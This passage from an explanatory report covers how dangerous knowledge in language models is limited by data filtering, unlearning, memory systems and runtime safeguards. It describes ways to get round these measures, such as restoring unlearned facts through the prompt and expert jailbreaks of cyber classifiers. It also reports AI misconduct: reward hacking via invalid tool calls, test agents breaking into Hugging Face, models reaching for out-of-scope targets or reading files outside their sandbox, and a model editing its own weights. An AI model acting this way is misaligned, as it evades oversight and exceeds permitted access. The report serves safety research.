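Filtering is much less effective against toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues (2025) removed toxic and other harmful text from a small model's pretraining data and found that, after safety training, the model was sometimes easier to manipulate than an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues examined two of these models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and was much more likely to give harmful answers when the prompt contained examples of them.

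They explain the difference by how much precise information each harm requires. The steps for modifying a virus appear in relatively few documents, and a model that has not been trained on them cannot easily guess them. A model can be abusive using words it learned from decent text, and it may also need training on some abusive text to recognise and avoid abuse. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence that recognising harm, knowing harmful facts and giving harmful answers can occur separately.

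A model kept ignorant of a dangerous subject may still be able to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that this model had learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether something is harmful.

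The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Even models trained with token filtering had trouble telling one medical field from another. A developer could probably teach such a model to decline everything about viruses, but would struggle to make it answer a question about vaccination while refusing one about making a virus more infectious.

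## Knowledge that enters while the model is running

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous facts that were missing from their weights but present in their context. A model can also work out facts that nobody gave it, and in some systems the weights change from day to day.

### How a frozen model uses a new fact

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts that no model could have learned in training, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, correctly answered 4% of questions about such facts without the fact in the prompt and 91% with it. An answer counted as correct if it contained the fact, even if it did not properly answer the question, so some of the 91% may reflect the model repeating the fact from the prompt.

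Other questions required more than repetition. One was whether a vessel made of Zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. It would not, because the cold would melt it. To answer, the model has to combine the melting point given in its context with the fact, stored in its weights, that liquid nitrogen is much colder than −10 °C.

Attention makes this possible by carrying information from the words "melts" and "−10" to the end of the text. The weights determine how this happens, but they contain nothing about Zorvathine. In the earlier notation,

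p(answer | question; W) is low, but p(answer | fact, question; W) is high

with the same W in both. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the weights learn nothing. Once the software clears the context, the model knows no more about Zorvathine than it did before.

### Returning removed knowledge through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that in-context learning undermines unlearning as a way to control dangerous content. In their example, a model understands six simple features that define three animals. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

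A developer now forbids the subject of tigers and removes the concept perfectly, as if the model had never trained on it. The model still understands "big", "striped" and "cat", because it needs them for permitted subjects. A user can write that a tiger is a big striped cat and then ask about tigers. If the developer also removes "striped", the model can no longer reason properly about zebras. With q for the question, d for the user's definition and W′ for the weights after unlearning, the claim is

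f(d, q; W′) ≈ f(q; W)

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning, which produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data, isn't enough, and that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs. These filters have limits too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

The argument is not backed by experiments, so its force depends on its premises. One premise is that the user needs to supply very little, which is true of the tiger because one short sentence can define it. But if a dangerous procedure has forty steps and the model is missing all forty, a user who can type them in already has the procedure. The more serious example has the same weakness. The developer removes every use of the word "bomb", a user describes a substance with the right properties, and the model works out a recipe from the chemistry it still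 knows. The developer has removed a name but left the dangerous knowledge more or less in place. A filter that deletes whole papers on a subject leaves a bigger gap for the user to fill.

The argument also holds only if an unlearned model can use the fact once it is back in the prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested this with invented authors from the TOFU dataset. They applied six unlearning methods to two chat models, then asked about the forgotten authors with the relevant information in the prompt. On Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by between 15.5% and 100%, depending on the method. RMU and two methods based on gradient ascent brought it almost to zero. One question was how an author worked his childhood in Kuwait into his books, and the prompt contained the answer. After RMU, the model only repeated the syllable "den".

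A model that merely lacked knowledge of this author could have copied the answer from the passage. The unlearning methods evidently did something other than remove facts, since they made the models perform badly whenever the subject came up. The assumption is therefore false for many existing unlearned models. It is more plausible for a model retrained without the data, which Shumailov and colleagues consider the most important case.

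A developer can also make it true on purpose. Peng and colleagues added a third term to the usual training objective:

loss = L_retain − λ · L_forget + μ · L_context

L_context measures how far the unlearned model's answers differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten information, and μ sets the weight given to this difference. When the prompt supplied the information, the average answer score (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on a larger Qwen model. Without the information, the models' answers changed by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Peng and colleagues had in mind private records and copyrighted books, which a user may legitimately paste into a prompt. A developer worried about virology might prefer that the model remain less able to use the forgotten information, even when a prompt supplies it.

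### Questions with the source passage supplied

O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test on dangerous biology. They took 1,000 abstracts from papers that their filter was meant to exclude and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They told it to write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. They then gave their models the questions both without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

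The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as one would roughly expect, because filtering kept the papers out of their training data but didn't stop them from using text in the prompt. When circuit breaking was added, a filtered model often failed to answer even when the passage in its prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking disrupts the activations that dangerous biology produces, and these arise whether the biology comes from the weights or from the prompt. However, no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested held against every combination of attacks.

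Each question needed only one abstract and was meant to be trivial for anyone who had read it, so the test measured whether the models could look up an answer, not whether a filtered model could read fifty papers and plan an experiment from them. The models were also small and had not been trained as assistants, so their results are weak evidence of how well a leading commercial model with the same gap in its knowledge would use such papers.

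### When the user could read the passage without the model

O'Brien and colleagues offer a reply to the worry about search. If a model can find a dangerous passage with a search tool, a person can use the same tool and read the passage without the model, so the model probably gives limited extra help. One can write this extra help, often called uplift, as

uplift = p(success | person, sources, model) − p(success | person, sources)

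If someone with the abstract already answers correctly 95% of the time, a model can raise their accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. The reply is therefore convincing for the open-book test, whose questions are designed to be easy for anyone who has the passage.

The argument that a model adds little when it draws on public text is much less convincing when people need help using that text. Boiler manuals are free online, but many people with a broken boiler still call a heating engineer. The manual may have sixty pages, and the boiler's owner may not understand the terms or know which page applies to a ticking noise. A model that reads the manual, asks when the ticking starts and suggests what to check first gives help that a search engine does not. If the first repair fails, the model can use the result to suggest another, even if the manual never mentions that failure.

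The same applies to dangerous subjects. A model might combine a condition from one paper with a method from another, explain a passage written for specialists, or work out why an experiment failed. A person could do all this without the model, but perhaps only after years of study. The reply also assumes that the person and the model have access to the same sources, which may be untrue if a provider connects its model to a specialist database. (O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could turn this to advantage by opening such databases only to trusted users.)

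No one knows how much a filtered model could contribute in these ways. It would lack the background that lets an expert spot mistakes quickly. But it would keep its general reasoning and much of its knowledge of ordinary chemistry, which both help with combining and troubleshooting. The reply therefore probably gets weaker as models get better at reasoning, even if the dangerous papers stay out of their training data.

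### Facts that a model works out for itself

Neither the weights nor the prompt needs to contain a fact for a model to produce it. Because the context includes what a model has already written, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Take the product of 4,817 and 369 again. A model might get it wrong if it has to answer immediately but right if it first writes

4,817 × 300 = 1,445,100

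4,817 × 60 = 289,020

4,817 × 9 = 43,353

and then adds the three lines to get 1,777,473.

Long reasoning makes premise 1 harder to apply. If everything a model could work out counts as knowledge in its weights, nobody can list what the weights hold, because the list grows with reasoning time. If only stored facts count, a developer could remove every stored fact on a subject and the model might still work some of them out. In terms of usable information, more reasoning time adds procedures to the set R without changing the weights.

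Models can also draw conclusions during training from hints scattered across many documents. Unlike conclusions reached through long reasoning, these are in the weights before anyone asks a question. This matters for filtering, because a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact may leave indirect evidence of it in ordinary laboratory protocols.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can use such hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with meaningless names. No single document was enough to identify a place. One might give the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance leaves at most two possible points, and a third is normally enough to tell which is correct.

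The researchers used five hidden cities with about 5,000 documents each, added some noise to the distances, and left out all known cities within 2,000 km. After fine-tuning, the model could often answer that City 50337 was Paris, and could name its country and typical food. The fine-tuning data included no such questions, and the prompt contained none of the distances. In other tasks, models inferred a coin's bias from individual flips, or a function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

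Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model was only recalling distances and solving the puzzle when asked. They put up to 200 of the same documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, without fine-tuning it on them or letting it reason step by step. It essentially failed on the city and coin tasks, so the fine-tuned model had probably worked out the answers during training. Those answers ended up in the weights even though the kind of search that looks for documents naming a dangerous fact would have found nothing in this training data.

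The ability was unreliable, and the model failed completely on some functions. The experiments also supplied thousands of tidy measurements, which are much better evidence than a model would find for most missing steps in virology. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. A later study, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), found a similar difference. Models first learned facts about fictional chatbots, then trained on examples of the chatbots' behaviour. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced the examples, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. Newer models are more capable than all four, so these limits may no longer apply.

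Developers can partly monitor reasoning in the context, because it leaves text that a classifier can read. *Out-of-Context Abduction* points out that inference without written steps is much harder to detect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early, simpler case of such inference. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the prompt did not mention the language. Similar inference might let a model rebuild a deleted fact from the related facts that remain.

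### Systems that add context

The argument's second premise is that the weights don't change while people use the model. Many products seem to learn from their users, but they do so in quite different ways:

| How the system takes in something new | What it keeps | Do the weights change? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and retrieval | Documents | No | In products |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Text about the user or task | No | In products, including ChatGPT |
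| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | The original ones need not, but the computation does | Common in fine-tuning |
| Retraining on users' reactions | A new version of the model | Yes, between versions | In Cursor's Composer |
| Learning while reading | Updated weights inside the model | Yes, during use | Research |

ChatGPT's memory belongs in the second row. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the first version, from April 2024, saved only what users told it to remember. A system that automatically processed earlier chats followed a year later. In June 2026 OpenAI replaced it with one that writes a prose profile of each user, with sections on subjects such as work and travel, and updates it in the background. The success rate for retrieving facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8%. OpenAI calls the process "dreaming", but it doesn't change the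 model. The profile is text that users can read and correct, and ChatGPT uses it as context.

Deleting a fact from this memory is simpler than unlearning it from the weights, but deleting the profile entry alone may not be enough. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, a German-language guide, notes that turning memory off does not delete earlier chats. If the user turns it on again, the system may extract the same information from them. To remove a fact as fully as possible, the user has to delete both the profile entry and the chats or files it came from. Deleting only the entry is like deleting a fact from the weights while leaving its supporting facts there, except that the user can find and read the sources of a memory entry.

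Text memories can also hold skills. In Tablan and Taylor (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, an AI agent's experience of each task becomes a set of rules in plain language, which the software retrieves when a similar task comes up. The models' weights stayed frozen, but their success rates rose as the memory filled. The researchers then gave Mistral Large the memory built up by Claude Sonnet 5, and the reverse. Each model did better with the other's memory than with none. The two models have different weights, so what they gained must have been in the text. (Both researchers work for a company that sells memory products, so independent replication would be welcome.)

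A provider could test a model's weights thoroughly for harmful knowledge and still miss what the deployed system can do. If the system's memory fills with notes on failed experiments, the model could become more useful to a poisoner over a few months, even though its weights have not changed.

### Systems that change weights

An adapter is a small set of weights that developers train and add to a finished model. In the most common kind, LoRA, the addition is the product of two narrow tables of numbers:

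W_new = W + B · A

If W is a square block of weights with 4,096 rows, it has about 16.8 million numbers. With the width of 16 that O'Neill and colleagues used, A and B together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A provider can leave W alone and load B and A alongside it, perhaps with a different pair for each customer. The original file would be unchanged, but the model would no longer compute the same answers.

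O'Neill and colleagues used adapters to write twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B one at a time, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. When they trained by repeating a single statement of each fact, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. When they trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, it correctly answered 46%. These answers were graded more strictly than those behind the 91% score for facts in the prompt, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, putting a fact in the prompt is clearly easier and doesn't damage the facts already in the weights.

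The forgotten facts had not disappeared, either. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases where repeated statements had left the model unable to answer any question about an earlier fact, a median of 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained. Training on new material can evidently suppress older knowledge without removing it, even when the suppression is unintended.

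This helps explain why developers are cautious about changing weights after release. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends putting new information into retrieval or memory first, watching how the system uses it, and updating the weights only with what proves stable. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the main drawback of later learning as "loss of certification". Benchmark results and safety reviews refer to one exact set of weights, so once the weights change, they no longer describe the model in use.

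Cursor, a company that makes coding software, keeps changing the weights of its coding model, Composer, after release. It described its method, called real-time reinforcement learning, in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the process starts by collecting billions of tokens from people's use of the model. Software then turns users' reactions into rewards, calculates how to adjust all the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so a regular customer could in principle use more than thirty different sets of weights in a week.

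Premise 2 remains true of each version, but a test result may be out of date the same day. Training on users' reactions can also teach the model things that nobody intended. Composer needs to call tools, for example to read a file, and the developers originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues corrected this by counting invalid calls as failures. Nothing suggests that Composer has acquired harmful knowledge in this way, but tests of coding quality would be unlikely to detect it.

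The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers let an open model with 27 billion weights edit those weights. They also gave it a set of graded maths answers and a programming workspace without training tools. In eight sessions the model submitted three edits, the best of which raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication in the ten days after the preprint appeared. An operator can prevent such edits by not letting the model write to the file that holds its weights.

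Other research aims to remove the boundary between context and weights. Researchers at NVIDIA have developed a form of test-time training, in which a model predicts each next token of the text it is reading and uses its errors to adjust some of its weights. In its simplest form, the method updates these weights by the same rule as pretraining, but while someone is using the model.

*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents Google's Titans design, which likewise updates a long-term memory inside the model as it runs. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model periodically converts recent context into "fast weights" before the software clears that context.

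*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. The paper's method alternates between use and "sleep". During sleep, the system trains newly activated weights to hold what the model recently took in, then trains the model further on examples the model has generated. When Google publicised the method in October 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* still treated its release as uncertain, with the phrase "if this design ships".

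If it does ship, premises 2 and 3 will both need revising. In today's systems, a filter that blocks a dangerous document affects only the context, but in a system that learns while reading, it would also keep the document's contents out of the weights. A runtime control would then partly determine what the weights hold. A document that the filter missed would also be harder to remove. An operator can remove a text memory by deleting the text and its sources, but removing the same information from updated weights would mean restoring an earlier version or trying unlearning.

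## What instructions, filters and access rules do to unchanged weights

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can control the text that goes in, the computation, and the text that comes out, all without changing a single weight. In compact form, a user receives

reply = g(f(s, x; W))

Here x is the user's text, s is the text the provider adds to it, and g is a filter that delivers, blocks or replaces the model's answer. Steering alters the activations while the software computes f. Access rules determine who may send x and which s and g apply to that person.

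The table lists the main controls. Most of the figures for Claude come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, reported in its system cards of June and September 2026.

| Control | What it acts on | What it leaves intact | Who can undo it | What tests from 2025 and 2026 show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The context | Weights, knowledge and trained refusals | Whoever writes the context: the provider in its own app, often the customer on an API | Harmful replies from Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.33% to 0.47% |
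| Safety policies supplied as text | The context of the answering model, or of a second model that checks it | The weights of both models | Whoever runs the model that reads the policy | Little evidence that isolates the policy's effect |
| Steering | The activations | The weights; the effect ends with the intervention | Whoever runs the computation | One method made Llama3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but worked much less well on two other models |
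| Classifiers | Whether a request or answer gets through | The answering model and everything it can do | The provider | An automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks on Claude Fable 5, against 57% on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access tiers | Who can use which version | Everything inside the model | The provider, or a thief who takes the weights | No comparable failure rate |

Anyone who has the weights and runs them on their own machines can omit all five.

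### Why an instruction depends on training

A system instruction is only more text in the context. Suppose someone gives a base model, fresh from pretraining, the line "Do not give doses of illegal drugs" followed by a question about doses. The model continues the document. It might add a second rule, or a reply in the style of an internet forum, because texts that begin this way often go on like that. Post-training changes W so that text in the place reserved for system instructions makes some answers less likely. One can write the effect of an instruction s on a question x as

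effect(s) = log p(harmful answer | x; W) − log p(harmful answer | s, x; W)

The same instruction can have a large, zero or even negative effect depending on the weights W. An instruction therefore relies on a disposition that training has already created. It also relies on some of the model's knowledge, since a model that has never learned what a viral vector is can't apply a rule about viral vectors.

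Anthropic tested the effect of its system prompt, the instructions that its chat service, claude.ai, puts before each conversation. It sent several models harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, first with no system prompt and then with this one. Its other runtime safeguards were off. The table shows how often the models gave harmful help.

| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
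|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

The first column shows the effect of trained refusals alone. With the prompt, Fable 5.1 gave about 11 times fewer harmful replies, while Opus 5 gave only 2.5 times fewer. The two models' prompts may have differed, as well as their weights. Many of Fable 5.1's failures were mild. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to make injecting safer, which the deliberately strict grading counted as harmful. The prompt also raised Fable 5.1's refusals of sensitive but legitimate requests from none to 0.34%.

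Longer conversations are harder to handle safely. In simulated ones about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of cases without claude.ai's system prompt and 100% with it. Reviewers noticed more generally that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. Businesses that use the model through the API don't get claude.ai's system prompt, so Anthropic encourages them to add similar instructions to their own.

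A model that tends to follow instructions can also follow bad ones. Mythos 5.1, the version of the same model for approved users, was more willing than other recent Claude models to say something false when the system prompt included an instruction to do so and the harm seemed low. A customer who writes the system prompt therefore has some of the same influence over the model as the provider.

A provider can also write a whole safety policy as text, with definitions, exceptions and examples, and give it to the answering model or to a second model that checks the conversation for violations. The provider can then change the policy in minutes by editing the document. Anthropic used a language model it calls a policy grader to pick out purely defensive coding sessions and count how many its safeguards had wrongly blocked. But Anthropic gives no error rate for the grader, so readers can learn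 little from this exercise about how reliably a model applies a written policy.

### Steering and classifiers

Steering adds a direction v to the activations h at one or more layers:

h_new = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength of the steering. In the experiments that separated harmfulness from refusal, steering could make Llama3 refuse nearly all harmless requests. Steering is therefore useful as a safeguard only if another component decides when to apply it.

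Anthropic came close to using steering in a product. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's original plan to limit Fable 5's help with building rival AI models, without telling the user, through methods such as modified prompts and steering vectors. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours, after strong criticism. Fable 5 now hands such requests to an older model and tells the user. One practical drawback of steering is that users can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's limits or the provider's intervention.

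Classifiers determine whether a conversation can continue. For cyber misuse, Anthropic runs two in sequence. The first is a probe that takes little compute and uses the model's activations to flag suspicious traffic among all requests. A separate language model, trained for this purpose, then checks the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic can retrain both classifiers without changing the model that answers.

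Even an accurate classifier blocks many innocent users when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would stop 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one past it:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

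If the provider closed the account after three blocked requests, the chance would fall to about 3%. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent. So a filter is much more useful to a provider that can recognise and exclude the person making the attempts.

Published tests of Fable 5's cyber classifiers had mixed results. In one, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short offensive task. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two ways to complete a particular task but no universal jailbreak, which would work for most or all cyber tasks.

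Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did better than the competitors, getting answers to single questions about offensive cyber work within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes obtain several steps of malicious activity in a row, though they couldn't reliably obtain a complete long task. The institute called these results interim and warned against comparing them with its tests of other models. They still matter more than the competition's many failed attempts, because one capable person is enough for serious misuse, and because the competitors couldn't automate their attempts through the API or return to an earlier point after a block.

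By September, outside testers had sent Fable 5.1 more than 13,000 requests. Anthropic reports that one group spent 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. Four of the group's sessions ended with an exploit, but only with outside help. Another company's automated attacker obtained useful information for 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

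Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Their reliability so depends partly on how fast the company notices a jailbreak and responds. A filter can also act late. In a test of 410 attempts to build exploits, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407, but only after an average of 27 turns of work.

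### One model under several sets of safeguards

Anthropic's two pairs of models are the clearest examples of different controls on the same weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is similar but less well documented. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI distinguishes the model's default configuration from Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, but does not say whether the two use the same weights.

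| Version | Weights | Who can use it | Advanced cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Same as Mythos 5 | The general public | Safeguards block them or send them to Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Same as Fable 5 | Vetted partners that defend critical software | The model can answer |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Same as Mythos 5.1 | The general public | Much as for Fable 5, but it may search source code for flaws |
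| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Same as Fable 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations | Anthropic planned to relax these safeguards through a verification programme |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | Not stated | ChatGPT subscribers and API customers | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring restrict them |
| GPT-6 Astra, advanced cyber access | Not stated | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue | The model can help with defensive work |

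Claude's safeguards make a large difference to how much help the public can get with writing exploits. Anthropic had models try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. A member of the public who asks Fable 5 for such an exploit should get roughly Opus 4.8's level of help, because the classifiers pass the request to that model. The API instead blocks the request and gives a reason, unless the developer has opted in to automatic fallback. Mythos 5.1 later reached 98.0% on the same test, and Fable 5.1 still falls back to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces.

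Providers can also change what the public version may do without retraining it. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. A provider can also offer part of a capability through a narrower product. Businesses on Claude's Enterprise plan can't use Mythos 5.1 directly, but any of them can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review.

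OpenAI says Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would get it within days. Access for advanced cyber work would remain more restricted.

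Some of Astra's protection is in its weights. On OpenAI's own set of attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training methods, so this figure should not count as evidence for runtime control. OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitors activity across conversations, and investigates suspicious accounts. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI considers higher risk, so two customers may get different answers to the same question.

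Combining layers helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If Astra complied with 8.5% of malicious requests and a classifier missed 5% of those, only 0.4% would succeed:

0.085 × 0.05 = 0.00425

That figure assumes that the model and the classifier fail independently. If a harmful request looks innocent enough for the model to answer, the classifier may miss it for the same reason, and the true figure would then be higher.

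### Testing with safeguards reduced

Developers have to know what a model can do before they can decide which safeguards it needs. Because of the safety gap, they can't learn this by testing only the protected version. If Anthropic had tested only Fable 5.1 for cyber skills, it would have seen roughly the results of Opus 4.8. It instead tested Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, partly because approved users would have access to those skills.

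OpenAI likewise published Astra's cyber results for Daybreak Blue access. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data might have included some of the test material, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities. A test with production safeguards on might not have revealed either result.

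Switching off the filters is not always enough to test what a model can do, because refusals learned in safety training remain in the weights. Developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version without that training. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic ran its expert trials and some automated tests on an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5, so part of the evidence about the final weights comes from slightly different ones. Anthropic did not compare the two versions directly, but expected them to have similar dangerous capabilities. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks.

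In one of these trials, ten PhD chemists worked on designing a novel chemical agent, seven with access to the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant extra help to the group that had it. The sample is very small, but the trial measured how useful the answers are to a person, which WMDP-Bio cannot do. Expert testers also found arithmetic errors, overoptimistic plans and invented quantities. The model presented the invented quantities as confidently as real ones, so a novice would have trouble telling them apart.

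Removing safeguards for a test creates risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI's production safeguards were off as part of the testing procedure. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. The Astra model was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to improve isolation and monitoring.

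OpenAI then built a test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra did not try in any. In a milder incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Safe testing therefore requires barriers around the computer system as well as controls on what the model may answer.

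### The case for keeping the knowledge

Legitimate users want many of the same abilities that make a model dangerous. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Removing those abilities would take them from defenders too, while attackers might still get them from another developer's model.

An exercise by Anthropic illustrates the same problem in biology. Six teams had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus, using Mythos 5. Each team had an expert in using language models and a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist on three teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team, and graders estimated that such plans would normally take 40 to 95 working days. Six teams are too few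 to show that the model cancels out a specialist's advantage. Anthropic still counted the result as its strongest single warning that the model might help with novel weapons, because the ability to replace rare experts is useful for both defence and weapons.

Runtime controls are also easier to adjust than weights. In an afternoon, a provider can relax a filter that blocks too many requests from nurses, or restore a capability for an approved laboratory. A developer that filters the training data has to retrain the model if the definition of dangerous material changes, though it can offer a filtered model to the public and one trained on all the data to trusted users.

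A further argument is that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the material it must refuse to provide. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) applies this idea in a method called Token Inoculation, which trains a model to produce hazardous answers only after a special marker. The provider leaves the marker out when serving the public.

The training has two stages. In the first, a model that can already follow instructions reads 5,000 papers on dangerous biology, mixed with ordinary text. Software scores each sentence by whether its wording is closer to the manipulation of organisms or to clinical care, and puts the marker before the 40.5% of sentences that score above a threshold. In the second stage, the model trains on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with the marker before the answer. It also trains on 500 of the same questions without the marker, followed by refusals,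 and on about 7,000 ordinary examples. The intended result is

p(hazardous answer | question, marker; W) is high

p(hazardous answer | question; W) is low

The marker contains no biology and means nothing before training. Everything that distinguishes the two cases, including the hazardous answer, is in W. Training supplies both the knowledge and the response to the marker, so Token Inoculation is an extreme example of how an instruction works.

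The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-14B. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The general score averages three parts of MMLU: biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology. The other columns come from questions without answer options.

| Version | WMDP-Bio | General score | WMDP-Bio answers with hazardous detail | Virology questions refused |
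|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 79.7 | 45.0% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training without the marked answers | 1.9 | 47.9 | 3.5% | 48.2% |
| RMU unlearning | 22.9 | 72.7 | 13.8% | 0% |

A score of 17.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing because the model refuses most of the questions and a refusal doesn't count as correct, so the low score doesn't show that the knowledge has gone. Token Inoculation kept 93% of the original general score, compared with 60% for ordinary refusal training. A model trained with RMU did nearly as well on multiple choice, but when it had to write an answer, it usually gave a wrong one, and these wrong answers sometimes contained usable hazardous details.

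With Token Inoculation, the model still refused nearly a third of the open-ended virology questions, which a medical student might reasonably ask. The method also worked less well on some other models. Llama 3.1-8B kept only 78% of its general score, and its WMDP-Bio accuracy was still 30.2%.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether knowledge makes refusals more precise. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100% and measured

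selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on MMLU) / (refusal rate on WMDP-Bio)

A model that refuses 90% of the hazardous questions and 30% of the legitimate ones scores 0.67 for selectivity, while one that refuses both equally often scores 0. Across 24 runs, selectivity tended to rise with the hazardous knowledge a model could still show after the marker. The relationship was moderate, with many exceptions (rank correlation ρ = 0.54, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together).

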